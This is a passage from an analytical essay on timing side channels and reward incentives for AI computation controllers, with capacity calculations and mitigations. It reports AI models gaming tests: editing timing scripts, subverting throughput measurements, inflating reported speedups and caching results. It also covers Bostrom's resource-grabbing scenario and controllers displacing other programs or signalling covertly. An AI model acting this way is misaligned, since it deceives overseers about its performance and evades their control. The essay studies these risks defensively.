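Nobody had trained any of these models to send signals. The observers did all the decoding, usually after collecting many examples, and they learned about the user's question or the model's answer.

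### How much a delay can carry

Suppose a system answers only yes or no, and an observer can tell apart 16 delays, from 1 to 16 seconds. The answer carries at most 1 bit and its timing carries at most

$$\log_2 16 = 4 \text{ bits}.$$

If every combination is possible, the system can produce 32 different outputs, so the factor-of-$N$ bound on a single answer is 32. A designer who counted only the words would calculate a bound of only 2.

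If all 16 delays are equally common, the average is 8.5 seconds, and a system that answers continuously gives about 10,000 answers a day. Their timing could carry about 40,000 bits, or roughly 5,000 characters of plain text. Noise reduces this capacity. If network traffic blurred the delays so that the observer could distinguish only four of them, each would carry 2 bits. But Lampson pointed out that noise alone does not close a channel, because a sender can repeat or encode a message until it gets through, however slowly. Cock and colleagues add that adding noise on purpose is an inefficient defence, since reducing a channel's capacity by more than a factor of ten takes a huge amount of noise.

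Language models seem to estimate their own running time poorly. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), GPT-5 typically overestimated its running time about sixfold. This would make it hard to plan a signal measured in seconds. A controller wouldn't need such an estimate, though, because running more steps reliably takes longer than running fewer.

### A warning that comes too late

A delay can change events even if nobody decodes it. Suppose a system privately warns a regulator that a bank will fail, and its controller decides how long the base network analyzes the bank's accounts before the warning goes out. The bank fails with probability 0.3 if the regulator has a day to arrange a rescue, and 0.9 if it has only an hour. Although the warning's wording is the same in both cases, sending it late is in practice a different act from sending it early.

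If the designers grade the warning on whether the bank fails, the early warning scores 0.3 on average and the late one 0.9. Training would then favour the longer analysis even if the extra computing never changed the forecast. If they grade it on archived cases instead, both warnings score the same, and any penalty for computing favours the early one. The source of the grade therefore matters here, as it did for the published forecasts, although the controller now affects the bank only through the timing of its warning.

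### The clock in the reward

Designers usually charge a controller for computing, like the cost $c$ in the formula for the value of a computation. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that the right charge depends on the price of processors and the value of the results to people. These are facts about the outside world, but a charge fixed before training gives the controller nothing to influence. If the charge is per second, however, the reward also depends on a measurement of the outside world that the controller may be able to change:

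$$R = A - \lambda t,$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $t$ is the measured time in seconds and $\lambda$ is the charge per second.

Let the time penalty $\lambda$ be 0.01 per second. Suppose an analysis takes 20 seconds when another program shares the machine and 10 seconds when it doesn't, and that 4 seconds of unnecessary memory traffic would slow the other program so much that the scheduling software moves it elsewhere. The penalty is then 0.20 for simply running the analysis and 0.14 for driving out the other program first. Training would favour driving it out, although every action involved is a computation. By the incentive criterion, the controller has an incentive to influence someone else's program. Penalising steps instead of seconds removes this incentive, because the unnecessary memory traffic adds steps and saves none.

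AI models have exploited time measurements more directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that models rewarded for making programs run faster sometimes altered the time measurement instead. More recent models have done the same. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an agent that had to make a program run four times faster edited the script that measured the speed. It reported a 5.1-fold improvement, most of which came from the edit. *InferenceBench* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.3 Codex reported 118 million pieces of text per second because it had subverted the measurement. It also passed the accuracy check, which required 121.6 correct answers, with 122.

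These models could write and run code, which most controllers cannot do. A controller that can only choose "another pass" or "stop" cannot edit a timer. The cases are therefore better evidence of the incentive to cheat than of a controller's ability to do so. But one shortcut needs very little access. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) found that some agents' programs saved their results and returned them when the test repeated the same calculation. A controller with scratch memory could learn to do something similar if developers timed it on repeated questions. This would make the system look faster than it is, but would probably do no other harm.

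*CANN Bench* (2026) requires the evaluator to keep control of the measurement and rejects runs in which the measurement may no longer be trustworthy. This prevents a program from changing the clock, but would not prevent a controller from reducing the actual running time by displacing another program.

### A circuit that picked up the radio

An optimisation process can exploit physical effects without understanding them. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. A program used electronic switches to connect ten transistors in different layouts, measured each circuit, and recombined the layouts that scored best. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator at the target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second.

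Some of the high-scoring circuits did not oscillate steadily. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, and amplified them. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron. The designers had not planned for either effect, but the search could use both because it tested physical circuits in a room with other electrical equipment.

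The parallel with a controller is limited. Bird and Layzell attribute the result partly to components that had no fixed role and responded to many kinds of disturbance. Digital hardware suppresses most such disturbances, so a controller choosing among digital operations has far fewer physical effects to exploit. The circuits also received signals rather than sending them. But running time and memory traffic still vary in digital hardware, and scoring by measured seconds gives training the same sort of physical feedback that the circuits had.

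### Acquiring more computers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more drastic possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A programmer specifies what counts as success and has software search for a solution. If the search is sophisticated enough to manage itself, it may first plan what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. Bostrom warns that it might produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating people who could interrupt the search, and that catastrophe could follow when the software carries out the plan.

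This assumes that the search's model of the world includes other computers and the people who might interrupt it, that its possible plans include ways to obtain those computers and stop those people, and that something can carry out the plans. A controller that can only run a step, read memory or stop does not meet the last two conditions, because no sequence of those actions amounts to buying a computer.

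A controller could cause a modest version of the problem using only its permitted actions. Many hosting services add processors automatically when a program keeps its existing ones busy, so repeatedly choosing "run another step" is in effect a request for more hardware. If a penalty for each second of running time made it worthwhile, the controller could learn to create unnecessary work so that later steps ran faster. It would not have to represent the extra processors or the fact that someone was paying for them. Because the service limits how many processors it adds, the result would be an expensive nuisance, far less serious than Bostrom's catastrophe.

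### What a controller would need in order to use a channel

A side channel is dangerous only if it serves some aim or habit of the controller. To signal through it, the controller also needs a receiver that can interpret the signal. Lampson's untrusted program had an owner who had planned the encoding and was waiting for the message, but an ordinary controller has no such receiver. A delay or a heavy load can have a physical effect without a receiver, but that effect has to help the controller's aim, and most delays don't.

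The controller also has to discover that it can use its timing to influence events outside the machine. If it is scored on fixed data with a penalty for each step, those outside effects never change its score, so training can't teach it that late warnings lead to more bank failures. A very capable controller might work this out from general knowledge, as the o3 checkpoints adjusted to a grader they had only read about, but it would still need a motive that training had not directly rewarded. For present-day controllers trained this way, I expect deliberate signalling to be much less of a concern than accidental leaks of users' information.

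Two copies of a controller on the same machine could in principle serve as sender and receiver. But Cock and colleagues explain that the receiver of a timing signal needs two clocks, so that it can notice one running fast or slow against the other. A controller that sees only its own count of steps has just one clock, and can't tell that another program has slowed it down. Keeping the time of day out of a controller's inputs is therefore a simple precaution, though it doesn't prevent signals to people, who can use their own clocks. Steven Lipner raised a similar difficulty in a 1975 reply to Lampson, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University. Giving each program its own artificial time may not close timing channels, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system.

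### Budgets, release times and separate machines

Designers can restrict these effects in several ways, and each restriction leaves something open.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum number of steps | open-ended delays and costs | a choice of any shorter running time |
| The same number of steps every time | the choice of when to stop | differences in memory traffic and in the time each step takes |
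| One fixed release time | signals and effects through the answer's timing | energy use and effects on other programs |
| A separate machine | effects on programs that would have shared the hardware | energy use and the answer's timing |

If a controller can stop after any of up to 16 steps, its choice of when to stop can convey up to 4 bits per answer. Requiring exactly 16 steps removes that choice, but it also removes the reason for using a stopping controller, which was to reduce computation. A controller that routes inputs or proposes statements would still be useful with a fixed number of steps.

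A fixed release time works only if it allows for the slowest case. Suppose 95% of questions take 1 second and the rest take 16. The average wait is then 1.75 seconds, and releasing every answer at 16 seconds makes the average wait about nine times as long. For urgent warnings this could be worse than the original problem, because every warning would be late. A designer could instead set an early deadline and release the best answer available by then, but this would reduce accuracy.

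Disguising running time adds much less overhead when natural delays vary little. Carlini and Nasr considered sending each piece of a language model's answer at a constant rate. At one piece every 80 milliseconds, this added less than 10% to network traffic and delayed each piece by 4 to 13 milliseconds. The overhead would be greater for a controller that sometimes runs two passes and sometimes twenty.

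Releasing answers only at a few permitted times is a compromise, but it is not enough by itself against someone who can observe repeatedly, according to an abstract from the computer science conference ETAPS (2019). With two permitted times, the timing of 1,000 answers could still carry 1,000 bits. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) showed that delaying outputs on a changing schedule can hold the total leakage to any chosen limit, with some loss of speed.

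One such schedule starts by releasing every answer after 1 second. If an answer isn't ready, the delay doubles for that answer and all later ones, and it never goes back down. With a maximum of 16 seconds, the delay can double only four times. Over 1,000 answers, each doubling either happens at one particular answer or never happens, which gives 1,001 possibilities. The complete timing record can therefore take at most $1{,}001^4$ forms, so it carries at most

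$$4\log_2 1{,}001 \approx 40 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 4,000 bits if the controller could choose among 16 delays each time. In a test on real websites, Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, kept the limit below 850 bits for 100,000 requests while adding about 30% to the waiting time. This limits information, but not harm. A controller that forced the delay up to 16 seconds early on would slow every later answer.

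Separating hardware can be very effective. When Song and colleagues put the two programs on separate memory controllers, the chips that manage access to memory, the observing program did no better than chance. But isolation within a single machine may be incomplete. Cock and colleagues studied seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers had proved that programs could not leak data through its stored files and records. Two programs could still communicate at 2,400 bits per second through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory they shared. Dividing the cache between them cut this to about 25 bits per second, in theory still enough to leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in just over 40 seconds. The sender was built for the purpose, so a controller not trained to signal would probably not come close to that rate.

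Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and budgets, schedules and partitions restrict only the channels that somebody has thought of. Training on fixed data with a penalty for steps doesn't require a list of channels, because using a channel can't raise the score, whether or not anyone has noticed it. But this training offers no protection if the controller accidentally acquires an outside aim, which is when a designer would most want the physical restrictions.
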